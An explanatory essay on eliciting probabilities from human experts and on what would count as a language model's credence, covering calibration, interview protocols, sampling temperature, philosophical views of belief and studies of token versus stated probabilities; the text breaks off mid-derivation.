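# Treating a language model as an expert witness: eliciting its credences

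## How do decision analysts get probabilities from human experts?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people who know a subject to state, in numbers, how likely they think something is. Public bodies and companies use it when they must make a decision before they have the data, for example on how far an invasive species will spread or how hard the ground might shake under a nuclear waste store. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, which sets out a seven-step procedure, calls it "one of the only options" when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say that nobody should use expert judgement in place of data they could still reasonably collect.

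Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now give percentage answers to the same questions in seconds and for very little money. Treating a model as an expert means asking which parts of the procedure still work on it, which requires a fairly exact idea of how the procedure works on people.

### Credence, calibration and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. A botanist with a credence of 0.7 that a certain weed will reach a certain valley by 2030 would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it does. Analysts insist on numbers because a word like "likely" may mean 0.6 to the botanist and 0.9 to the official who reads her report.

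One outcome settles very little about a credence. If the weed never arrives, 0.7 may still have been a sensible number in the light of what the botanist knew. An analyst can learn more from a long record. A source is calibrated when the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time, and so on for other levels. Here is the record of an invented forecaster who made 170 claims:

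| Stated credence | Claims made | Expected true if calibrated | Actually true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 21 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 36 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 38 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 85% |

She is well calibrated when she admits to guessing, but the gap between her stated probabilities and how often she is right grows as her confidence rises. Luck could explain part of it. For a calibrated forecaster making unrelated claims, the count in the 0.7 row would typically differ from 42 by three or four, so 36 might be a bad run. The count in the 0.9 row would typically differ from 45 by about two, so 38 is too far off to be a bad run. If a forecaster had only ten claims on record, the analyst couldn't tell whether she was overconfident or unlucky.

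A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Analysts therefore also want forecasts to be informative, meaning that they depart from the average when there is reason to.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent when it obeys the probability axioms: no probability is below 0, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the botanist gives a probability of 0.7 that the weed will arrive by 2030 and 0.4 that it won't. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so she would lose 10 cents either way. Someone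 with coherent probabilities avoids this sure loss but may still be wrong about nearly everything.

### The interview

The one-to-one interview took much of its shape at Stanford Research Institute in California. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes the practice of the institute's decision analysts. It calls the method probability encoding and defines it as "extracting and quantifying individual judgment" about uncertain quantities. The institute's handbook, *Probability Encoding Manual* (Matheson and Stael von Holstein, 1978), was written with money from the Pentagon's research agency. Versions of the interview differ in detail, but the steps below follow a typical order. In this invented example, a water company wants to know how full its reservoir will be at the end of the summer, and an analyst interviews a hydrologist.

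The analyst first defines the quantity so that somebody could check it. For example, the analyst might replace "How bad will the drought be?" with "What percentage of its capacity will the reservoir hold at noon on 30 September, by the company's own gauge?" A common test is to imagine asking a clairvoyant who can see the future but has no judgement. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what a word in the question means, the question needs more work. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* similarly recommends asking for quantities that the expert might observe directly, which for a hydrologist would mean water levels rather than probabilities.

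The analyst then warns the expert about biases. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, trace some biases to faulty thinking and others to a wish for a particular result, and they find experts subject to both. The hydrologist may remember last year's drought too vividly, or she may want the reservoir to do well because she designed it. The analyst explains the common errors, gives her practice questions and tells her how she did. It is unclear how much this helps. Hanea and colleagues say that the advice on training comes from good practice rather than formal studies, apart from some work on undergraduates, and they list "Does de-biasing work?" among their field's open questions.

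The analyst then asks the hydrologist for the extremes of her range. She sees a 1-in-20 chance that the level will end up below 35%, and a 1-in-20 chance that it will end up above 90%. The analyst asks her to imagine that the gauge reads 28% on the day and to explain how that happened. People who try this often widen their range. The analyst asks only afterwards for her median, the level she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low (62%), and for the quarter points (50% and 75%). If she had named 62% first, she would probably have worked outwards from it and given too narrow a range.

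Upper and lower bounds are harder to interpret when the estimate is the probability of a one-off event. An expert can give 0.3 as her probability that a dam gate will fail this year, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, but nobody can say what would make those bounds correct. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for them, because looking for reasons to go higher or lower may improve the best estimate, but would leave them out of the calculation. They admit that this benefit is a plausible intuition that hasn't been tested enough, and Cooke's protocol, one of the established ones, advises against the practice.

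Later in the session the analyst asks again in another form, this time for the probability that the reservoir will be below 40%. The hydrologist says 0.3. But she has already put the lower quarter point at 50%, which gives a total probability of only 0.25 to all levels below 50%, including those below 40%. The analyst points out that the two answers are incoherent and lets her decide which one to change. Another check doesn't require her to state a probability. The analyst offers her a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the reservoir ends up below 40%, and the second if a spinning wheel stops on its red sector. The analyst adjusts the size of the sector until she has no preference between the bets. The red share of the wheel is then her credence.

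The analyst then shows her the consequences of her figures. If the company bans garden hoses whenever the reservoir falls below half, those figures imply a one-in-four chance of a ban this autumn. She may realize that she doesn't believe this and correct a number she gave carelessly. But she may also lower the number because she dislikes the thought of a ban, in which case the analyst has introduced a motivational bias by showing her the consequences.

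Finally, the analyst records the expert's reasons, including the rainfall records she relied on, what she assumed about demand, and what would change her mind. Hanea and colleagues consider such reasons critically important to whoever has to act on the numbers. The reasons also reveal misunderstandings, such as one expert taking "capacity" to include the unusable water at the bottom.

Much of expert elicitation relies on practitioners' judgment. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that the recommendations for almost every choice of method lack empirical evidence. This matters when comparing experts with language models, because a step that fails on a model may never have been shown to help people.

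Most real elicitations use several experts, and four named protocols differ mainly in how they combine the experts' judgments. In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads the experts through a discussion to one probability distribution for the group. In Delphi, experts answer over repeated rounds and receive anonymous feedback from the other participants between them. In the IDEA protocol, experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the analyst averages. Cooke's classical model uses performance weighting, in which a formula weights experts by how calibrated and how informative they were on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Analysts have used SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's model in a total of more than a hundred commissioned studies, but Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to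 show which works best.

### Overconfidence and anchoring

One of the biases that the interview guards against is overconfidence, which shows up as ranges that are too narrow. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. If the engineers had been well calibrated, three or four of the seven ranges would on average have contained the true height, but none did.

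If the engineers' errors were unrelated, calibrated experts would do that badly only once in 128 tries. But all seven were judging the same clay, and one unusual feature of it could have misled them all. The result is therefore weaker evidence that any one engineer was poorly calibrated than the odds suggest, though it is better evidence that seven specialists can make the same mistake.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward whatever number they have just seen. In the best-known demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45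 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

Those subjects were not experts on the United Nations. For experts at work, Hanea and colleagues cite a few sets of IDEA data in which people held strongly to their first judgements and changed them only when they heard good reasons to. This may be partly anchoring and partly what one would want of an expert, and the data do not separate the two.

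### How a language model produces an answer

A language model arrives at its number differently. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. A program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

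A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Changing the temperature changes the probabilities of a model's answers without changing its underlying scores or anything it learned about the subject. For example, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and "Unclear" 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores yield about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the top token, so the answer is always "Yes".

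A language model gives at least two kinds of probability. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to a possible next piece of text, such as "Yes". A stated probability is one the model writes in its answer, such as "70%", and the program samples those characters the same way it samples any other text. Many current models also write pages of reasoning before they answer. Each sentence becomes input for the next, so sampling different text early on can change the final figure.

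The model's input is the whole conversation, including instructions that the user may never see. The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, normally don't change between conversations, and nothing from one conversation reaches another unless software copies it in. An instance is the weights together with the text of one conversation. If an analyst asks a question twice in the same conversation, the first answer is available to the instance the second time, as it was to the hydrologist. The analyst can instead ask again in a new conversation, where the instance has no trace of the first answer, which no interviewer can do with a person.

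Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people, so its token probabilities reflect what people tend to write. In post-training, developers make it a useful assistant by training it further on example answers, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can check. This stage changes how likely the model is to answer in a given style, including how sure it sounds. It also gives the model a default persona, a character it speaks as, which a user's prompt can replace.

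An early attempt to run a human protocol on models used nearly all of this. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) had a model write itself a role beginning "You are a...", and told it to follow an elicitation protocol. They required a probability distribution in a fixed format because models tended to hedge or to advise the user to consult a real expert. The models they used are long out of date, but anyone who elicits from a model still has to choose a role, a protocol and a temperature. Selby and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes the random variation between runs but also hides how easily the answer could have come out differently.

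### The model as a witness

Courts have long heard expert opinions on matters the jury cannot judge for itself. In a US federal court, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge first considers the witness's qualifications, then whether the testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. If the judge lets the witness testify, the other side can cross-examine. Treating a language model as an expert witness means examining its qualifications, its methods and its answers under questioning before accepting or dismissing the first probability it gives.

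The test of qualifications is the easiest to get wrong. Hanea and colleagues report research that found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and their credentials or peers' recommendations. By the same reasoning, a model's fame or medical exam score is a poor reason to trust its probabilities, and its record on similar questions is a better one.

US rule-makers have been trying to write similar tests for machines. Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would hold AI output to the standards of Rule 702 when a party offers it without an expert. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the drafting committee recommended no action in May 2026, revised the text so that the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, and planned to consult technologists in the autumn. The rule is not in force. Bloomberg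 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee worried mainly about cross-examination. Furman writes that an AI process cannot be cross-examined, so he doubts that the hearsay rule, which generally keeps a witness from repeating what someone else said, applies to AI output. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the rule to AI output. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

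Unlike the committee's examples, a program that compares works of art and a facial recognition system, a language model can answer follow-up questions. But it answers without an oath or a fear of perjury, and a new instance has no memory of what an earlier one answered. The note to the draft rule suggests some substitutes, such as validating the system in circumstances similar to the case, checking whether anyone can reproduce the output, and bringing out earlier inconsistent answers. Decision analysts do much the same when they use seed questions and ask a question again in another form. They can repeat these checks on a model thousands of times, far more than a human expert would tolerate.

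### Six assumptions behind elicitation

The interview, the protocols and the courtroom tests all rely on assumptions about the expert, six of which matter most for language models.

1. The credence exists before the question. "Extracting" a judgement, in Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein's word, requires one to be there already. An expert who makes up a number on hearing the question gives the analyst something that the procedure has partly created. This happens with people too, above all on questions they have never thought about.

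2. The same credence lies behind every way of asking. When the hydrologist's answers clashed, the analyst took at least one of them for a slip and asked her to find it. If each form of the question drew on a different state of mind, there would be no single number for either answer to miss.

3. The expert can tell what it is. The betting wheel makes this easier, since people often find it simpler to choose between two bets than to name a figure. She must still be able to notice which bet she prefers, and why.

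4. The expert gains or loses by the report. Reputation, pay and professional conscience all give people a reason to answer carefully and honestly. Proper scoring rules, formulas under which stating one's actual credence gives the best expected score, have a grip only on someone who cares about the score.

5. Past performance carries over to new questions. Hanea and colleagues call this the main assumption behind testing experts on questions with known answers. They want the test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, because they see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to transfer to another.

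6. Experts on a panel err partly independently. Averaging cancels the errors that experts do not share and leaves the shared ones untouched, as it would have done with the seven engineers. SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's model all collect the first answers in private for this reason, but privacy cannot undo a common education or a common source of data.

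## What would count as a language model's credence?

An analyst who asks a hydrologist for a probability assumes that she has credences and worries only about eliciting them without distortion. From a language model, the analyst can get at least three numbers: the probability it writes, the share of repeated runs in which it gives a certain answer, and the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". These often differ. To decide which of them, if any, is the model's credence, the analyst needs some view of what a credence is, which philosophers have long debated.

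### Three views of credence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) set out the two traditional answers. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes her to act. The hydrologist recommends a hose ban because she is fairly sure that the reservoir will run low and she wants to keep the taps running. A model would have credences in this sense only if it had internal states that represented degrees of confidence in propositions and helped to produce its answers. It would not need neurons if what a state does is enough to make it a credence.

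Behaviourists, including many economists, treat a credence as a construct that a theorist derives from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among gambles follow certain rules (for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), exactly one set of credences represents her as always choosing the gamble with the best expected result. The betting wheel fits this view well because its result doesn't have to match anything in the hydrologist's head. To have credences in this sense, a model would have to make consistent choices. If it prefers a bet on rain to a bet on red with a wheel that is 60% red, but after a change of wording prefers a bet on red with a wheel that is 50% red to the bet on rain, no single credence fits both choices.

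Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett say that a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of what it does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a rough definition: a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Dennett, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), called anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, whether a model has a credence depends mostly on its behaviour and little on its machinery, and the same credence ought to predict what the model says, which bets it takes and what it recommends. Describing a model this way is useful only if the interpreter also says what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances, because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs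 have beliefs*, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

Philosophers disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use to work out what a subject believes. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson used only the subject's behaviour, while David Lewis started from all the physical facts about the subject. Lewis admitted that nobody could do this for a person. It is closer to being practical for a language model, because researchers can record every step of its computation, though they can't yet translate those steps into a list of beliefs.

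The three views can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a model writes that a dam gate has a 30% chance of failing this year, yet always chooses a bet that the gate will fail over a bet, for the same prize, that a half-red wheel will land on red. If its choices are otherwise consistent, a behaviourist will put its credence in failure above 0.5 and ignore what it wrote. A mentalist will say that at least one of the two outputs misrepresents the model's credence, and will want to examine its internals. An interpretationist will look for the number that best predicts everything the model does about the gate, and if no number predicts much, will conclude that the model has no credence about it.

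They also bear on whether the credence exists before the model reads the question. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgements active at a given moment. He would place a neural network's standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgements in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A model might well have a standing belief about Paris, but its credence about one dam gate probably exists, if at all, only once an instance has read the question.

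### Do researchers mean it, and are they right?

Machine learning papers routinely report how confident a model is. Keeling and Street defend three claims about such reports.

Keeling and Street claim that when researchers attribute confidence to language models, they generally mean it literally. They consider two other readings. The talk of confidence might refer only to token probabilities, but researchers ascribe to models confidence about films and medicine, not just about which word comes next. Or it might refer to useful numbers that engineers can extract from a model, whether or not the model believes anything. They reply that many researchers say they want honest models, and that some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if there is something besides the imitation for the model to be honest about.

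This is a good account of what those researchers mean, but a water company doesn't have to mean the same thing. It can treat a model like a rain gauge and check its calibration without deciding whether it has beliefs. The company then loses the usual reason for expecting interview techniques to work. An analyst who corrects for anchoring, or pays for honesty, assumes that the expert has a credence that her first answer may not have matched.

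Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. They read the question in the mentalist sense. They set aside models' reports about themselves, because developers train models to reproduce human language, and humans talk about how sure they are. They see more promise in arguing that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model that navigates a simulated room by typed commands and then describes the layout may be tracking how likely it is that the door is on the left. But it may instead be using statistical patterns in language that don't require credences. Researchers can also predict from a model's internal activity, better than by chance, whether a statement it is reading is true. Keeling and Street accept this as a sign that the model has some attitude to the statement, but not necessarily a belief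 or an attitude that comes in degrees.

Their epistemic claim matters most to an analyst. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them accurately, so most published statements about a model's confidence could be false.

### What the three readings leave out

The simplest answer is that a model's credence is the probability it states. Keeling and Street object that a program draws the reply at random from the many the model could have given, so whether a particular reply matches the credence is a matter of chance. Taken alone, this is not a strong objection. If 95 replies in 100 fall between 93% and 97%, chance makes little difference, and people's reports vary too. Their point about imitation is harder to answer. A model may write "about 70%" because people who write about such things tend to, and repeating the question a thousand times would not reveal this.

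The analyst can instead ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. Keeling and Street use the example of who directed the film *Fight Club*. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 separate runs, researchers infer a credence of around 0.95 in that answer. If it names him in 40 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they infer a credence in Fincher of about 0.4.

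But the count depends on settings that the user chooses. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3 at a temperature of 1. In 100 runs it will output "Yes" about 70 times. At a temperature of 0.5 it will output "Yes" about 84 times, and at a temperature of 2 about 60 times. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping only enough of the most probable ones to reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 0.6, only "Yes" is left and the model outputs it every time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and discarding nothing, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal credences.

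How often a model gives an answer when asked repeatedly may not match its credence. Suppose a person is 70% sure that Fincher directed a certain film, and she is asked about it 100 times, with her memory wiped after each answer. She would presumably say yes every time, because yes is her best guess. Training that rewards correct answers pushes a model in the same direction. If 70% of such claims are true, always saying "Yes" is right 70% of the time, while saying it at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). A well-trained model could therefore give the same answer every time while its credence, if it has one, is 0.7.

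### From the word "Yes" to a proposition

The remaining reading skips the sampling and takes the token probabilities directly. But credences attach to propositions and token probabilities attach to pieces of text, so the analyst needs a rule for getting from one to the other. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and examine three. Suppose that, on reading "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", a model assigns these probabilities to the next token:

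| "Yes" | "yes" | "No" | "probably" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The simple principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.60. It fails because it leaves out the probability of other answers that would affirm the same thing, such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely".

The additive principle adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, which here gives a credence of 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. But doing the same for the tokens that mean no gives a credence of 0.15 that Fincher did not direct the film, and the two credences sum to only 0.85. The missing 0.15 went to tokens that neither affirm nor deny, some of which, such as "triangle", are irrelevant to the question. Under this principle, a model that put half its probability on irrelevant tokens could never have a credence above 0.5.

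The normalised principle therefore counts only the tokens that mean yes or no:

$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{yes tokens})}{P(\text{yes tokens}) + P(\text{no tokens})} = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.15} \approx 0.82.$$

This excludes "triangle", as it should, but it also excludes "probably". Keeling and Street argue that if "Yes" counts as evidence because of what it means, "probably" must count too, since it also expresses an attitude to the proposition. But there is no obvious way to count it, because the word expresses one degree of confidence and the model assigns a separate probability to the word.

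How "probably" is treated hardly matters in the example, because counting it as a yes only raises the result to 0.84. But a model that hedges more might assign 0.55 to "probably", 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.10 to "No". The normalised principle, which uses only the 40% of the probability on "Yes" and "No", then gives 0.75. Counting "probably" as a yes gives 0.89, while treating "Yes" as certainty and "probably" as a report of 0.7 gives 0.72. An analyst would have to choose among these methods arbitrarily.

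The normalised credence also depends on temperature. If the figures in the table hold at a temperature of 1, it becomes 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.74 at 2. The wording of the question also shifts the token probabilities, so "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can give a different result from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", though both ask about the same proposition. Any principle that uses one wording needs a reason for choosing it over the others. Averaging over many wordings would avoid favouring one, but Keeling and Street would still ask why the average should be the credence.

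### A defence of the ratio

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) had defended the normalised formula a month earlier in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They start from the idea, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection, that the strength of a model's belief shows in how likely it is to answer "yes" when asked whether something is the case. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and divide by the total for assent and dissent. For practical purposes they would accept just "yes" and "no". If that means the capitalised tokens in the example, the result is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

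The definition deliberately excludes hedged answers, which partly answers the objection about "probably". A speaker should say "I'm certain" only if her credence is very high, and checking whether a model meets this standard requires a measure of its credence that doesn't rely on the hedge. That is a sensible reason for the exclusion, but it doesn't help with a model that hedges most of the time, whose credence would then depend on the unhedged replies it rarely gives. The definition also fixes one wording, "Is it the case that...?", with no reason given for choosing it. And it assumes that a more confident model is more likely to say yes, which is not true of a model that always gives its best guess.

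Hofweber and colleagues then ask whether such credences ought to be coherent. The norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, and they think the same holds for a model that has only learned to predict text. Its internal states are good or bad according to how well they help predict the training text, much of which contradicts itself, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. Post-training can make truth the standard for the model's states if people reward it for truthful answers. Cameras that connect the model to the world could do the same, as could training text selected for being true.

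They say that once a model aims at truth, an argument by the philosopher James Joyce applies to it as it does to people. We can score the botanist who gives 0.7 to the weed's arrival and 0.4 to its non-arrival by adding up the squared distances between her credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A lower score is better. If the weed arrives, she scores 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and if it doesn't, she scores 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85. With the coherent credences 0.65 and 0.35, she would have scored 0.245 or 0.845, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

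On this account, a model's credences can be incoherent and still count as credences, which seems right, since people's can too. But this makes incoherence hard to interpret. If a model assents to both a statement and its negation, it may be irrational, or it may have correctly learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues say it is hard to tell which with present models. They also limit their definition to models that answer as they believe, so it can't be used on a model that lies. Human raters also reward what they think is true, which isn't always true.

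### Four standards for something belief-like

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that anyone will find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, because it isn't clear that models have preferences and nobody can pay them. But researchers can see and alter everything that happens inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what an internal representation would need to function as a belief, and propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

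- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about things that the model ought to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. For credences, a proper scoring rule would measure this. Disputed questions and future events are no use as tests, although those are the questions on which people most want to know what a model thinks.
- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey the probability axioms and stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning. It should also extend to combinations, so that anyone who can read off the model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was French" can read off its belief in both together.
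- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. A representation that worked only for numbers would be of little help in finding out what the model believes about anything else.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it in producing text. If researchers alter the representation so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should start giving worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

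No single standard is enough. The properties "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to check online" would match the truth on nearly any test set of settled facts, and both can satisfy the coherence checks that researchers have used. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards and found strong results on accuracy and use but only moderate coherence.

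The standards combine two of the older views. Use is a mentalist standard because it requires the state to cause behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience, since a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that no simple method could read. They would say that such a model has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

### How far the readings disagree

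Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards for what happens inside a model, but an analyst can check coherence from outside by asking the model about a statement and then about its negation. The analyst doesn't need to know the right answers to do this.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did this for two readings of the same weights. They used Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, and 160 short texts, each calling for exactly one of three labels. For 100 of the texts, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were medical questions with passages of research, to be labelled affirmative, negative or inconclusive. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs. They took one set of probabilities from the first token of a one-word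 answer, using the normalised formula, and got the other by asking the model to write its probabilities.

| | First-token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the sum of a pair | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of a pair (should be 1) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "No" to both questions | 196 of 480 | 10 of 480 |
| "Yes" to both questions | 4 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
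| Average for "the label is X" (should be 0.33) | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Average for "the label is not X" (should be 0.67) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The model leans towards rejecting every statement when we read its credences from its first tokens. It gave an average of 0.11 to the statement that the label was "entailment" and only 0.42 to the statement that it wasn't. Its stated probabilities lean slightly towards accepting every statement. The two readings differ by about 0.2 on average on the negated questions, which is enough to change many decisions.

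Irrelevant tokens can't explain this error. The words for yes and no typically had about 97% of the probability, and leaving out the cases where they had less than 80% barely changed the error. Sensitivity to wording did far more harm than the loss of probability to irrelevant tokens, which is the weakness that separates the additive principle from the normalised one.

Stated probabilities do better on this test, but they are crude. The model's 960 stated answers took only eight values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of them. When a stated pair was wrong, it was often badly wrong. It would be hard to use such answers to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, a difference that an analyst spends much of an interview trying to pin down.

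Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to return probabilities instead of text. Its average error was 0.064, about half that of Qwen's stated probabilities, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average when the researchers asked about each label separately. Models need not be this incoherent. Li and colleagues cite other work in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, and they ran Qwen with its reasoning turned off, so larger or reasoning models may well do better. Even perfect coherence would not prove much, because a system that always answered 1/3 to "is X" and 2/3 to "is not X" would pass every coherence check without knowing anything about the texts.

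One weakness of the comparison is that the two readings came from different prompts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, removed this weakness by holding the answer fixed. They had five open models answer questions from four sets of test questions, giving a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Then they measured the token probability of the guess's exact words after different prompts. That probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess. The higher figure was usually better calibrated where the models were right more than half the time, but never where they were right less than half the time.

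The prompt affected how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as their scale. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the token probability ranked them correctly 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The stated probability did so 70% of the time. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt clearly reversed which of the two measures ranked answers better. That may be why earlier studies disagree about whether token probabilities or stated ones are better. Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Without it, a chat model may be about to open with a full sentence, so it could give the single word "Paris" a low probability even if it is confident that Paris is the capital of France.

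Kim and Kang did not test the frequency of repeated answers, but they cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues that found agreement among repeated answers to be a better guide than stated confidence. Fair comparisons of all three readings are scarce.

Token probabilities have a further problem with models that reason before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the probability of the first token does not measure the answer such a model eventually gives. The analyst could read the token probability after the reasoning instead, but by then the model has often written its conclusion, and the next token mostly repeats it.

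In practice, the stated probability is therefore the usual starting point, and some evidence suggests that it is more than a rough copy of the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a Gemma model's internal activity just after its answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities could explain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which treats each answer as an imperfect measurement of a latent belief, found stated probabilities to be relatively good measurements, especially in highly capable models. But when Kim and Kang gave smaller models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right, the models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they leaned towards their own wrong answers.

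## Does asking in different ways give the same answer?

Analysts rarely trust a single form of a question. Suppose the water company wants to know how likely the reservoir is to end the summer more than 80% full. The analyst could get the hydrologist's view in five ways:

| Form of the question | Her answer | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "25%" | 0.25 |
| Odds | "1 to 4" | 0.20 |
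| Complement | "85% that it won't" | 0.15 |
| Probability wheel | No preference between the bets when 22% of the wheel is red | 0.22 |
| Quantiles | A 1-in-4 chance of ending above 75% full and a 1-in-20 chance of ending above 90% | About 0.18 |

Each way of asking has its own strengths or pitfalls. Asking directly for a probability invites round numbers. Odds suit rare events, where few people have a feel for the difference between 0.2% and 0.5%. Asking for the probability that the reservoir won't fill makes the expert think of reasons why it might not. With quantiles, the analyst fixes the probabilities and asks for the water levels, which avoids suggesting that a level of 80% is special.

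The analyst treats the five numbers, which average 0.20, as readings of one credence, each with some error. But most analysts would first show the expert the spread and ask her to explain it. While working out why she gave both 0.25 and 0.15, she may remember that the company plans to release water in August, which is more useful to the analyst than the average.

### When averaging helps

Call her credence $c$. Her answer to form $k$ is then $c + b + e_k$, where $b$ is a bias that affects every form and $e_k$ is an error peculiar to one. If the $e_k$ are independent and typically of size $\sigma$, the average of $K$ answers has an expected squared error of

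$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

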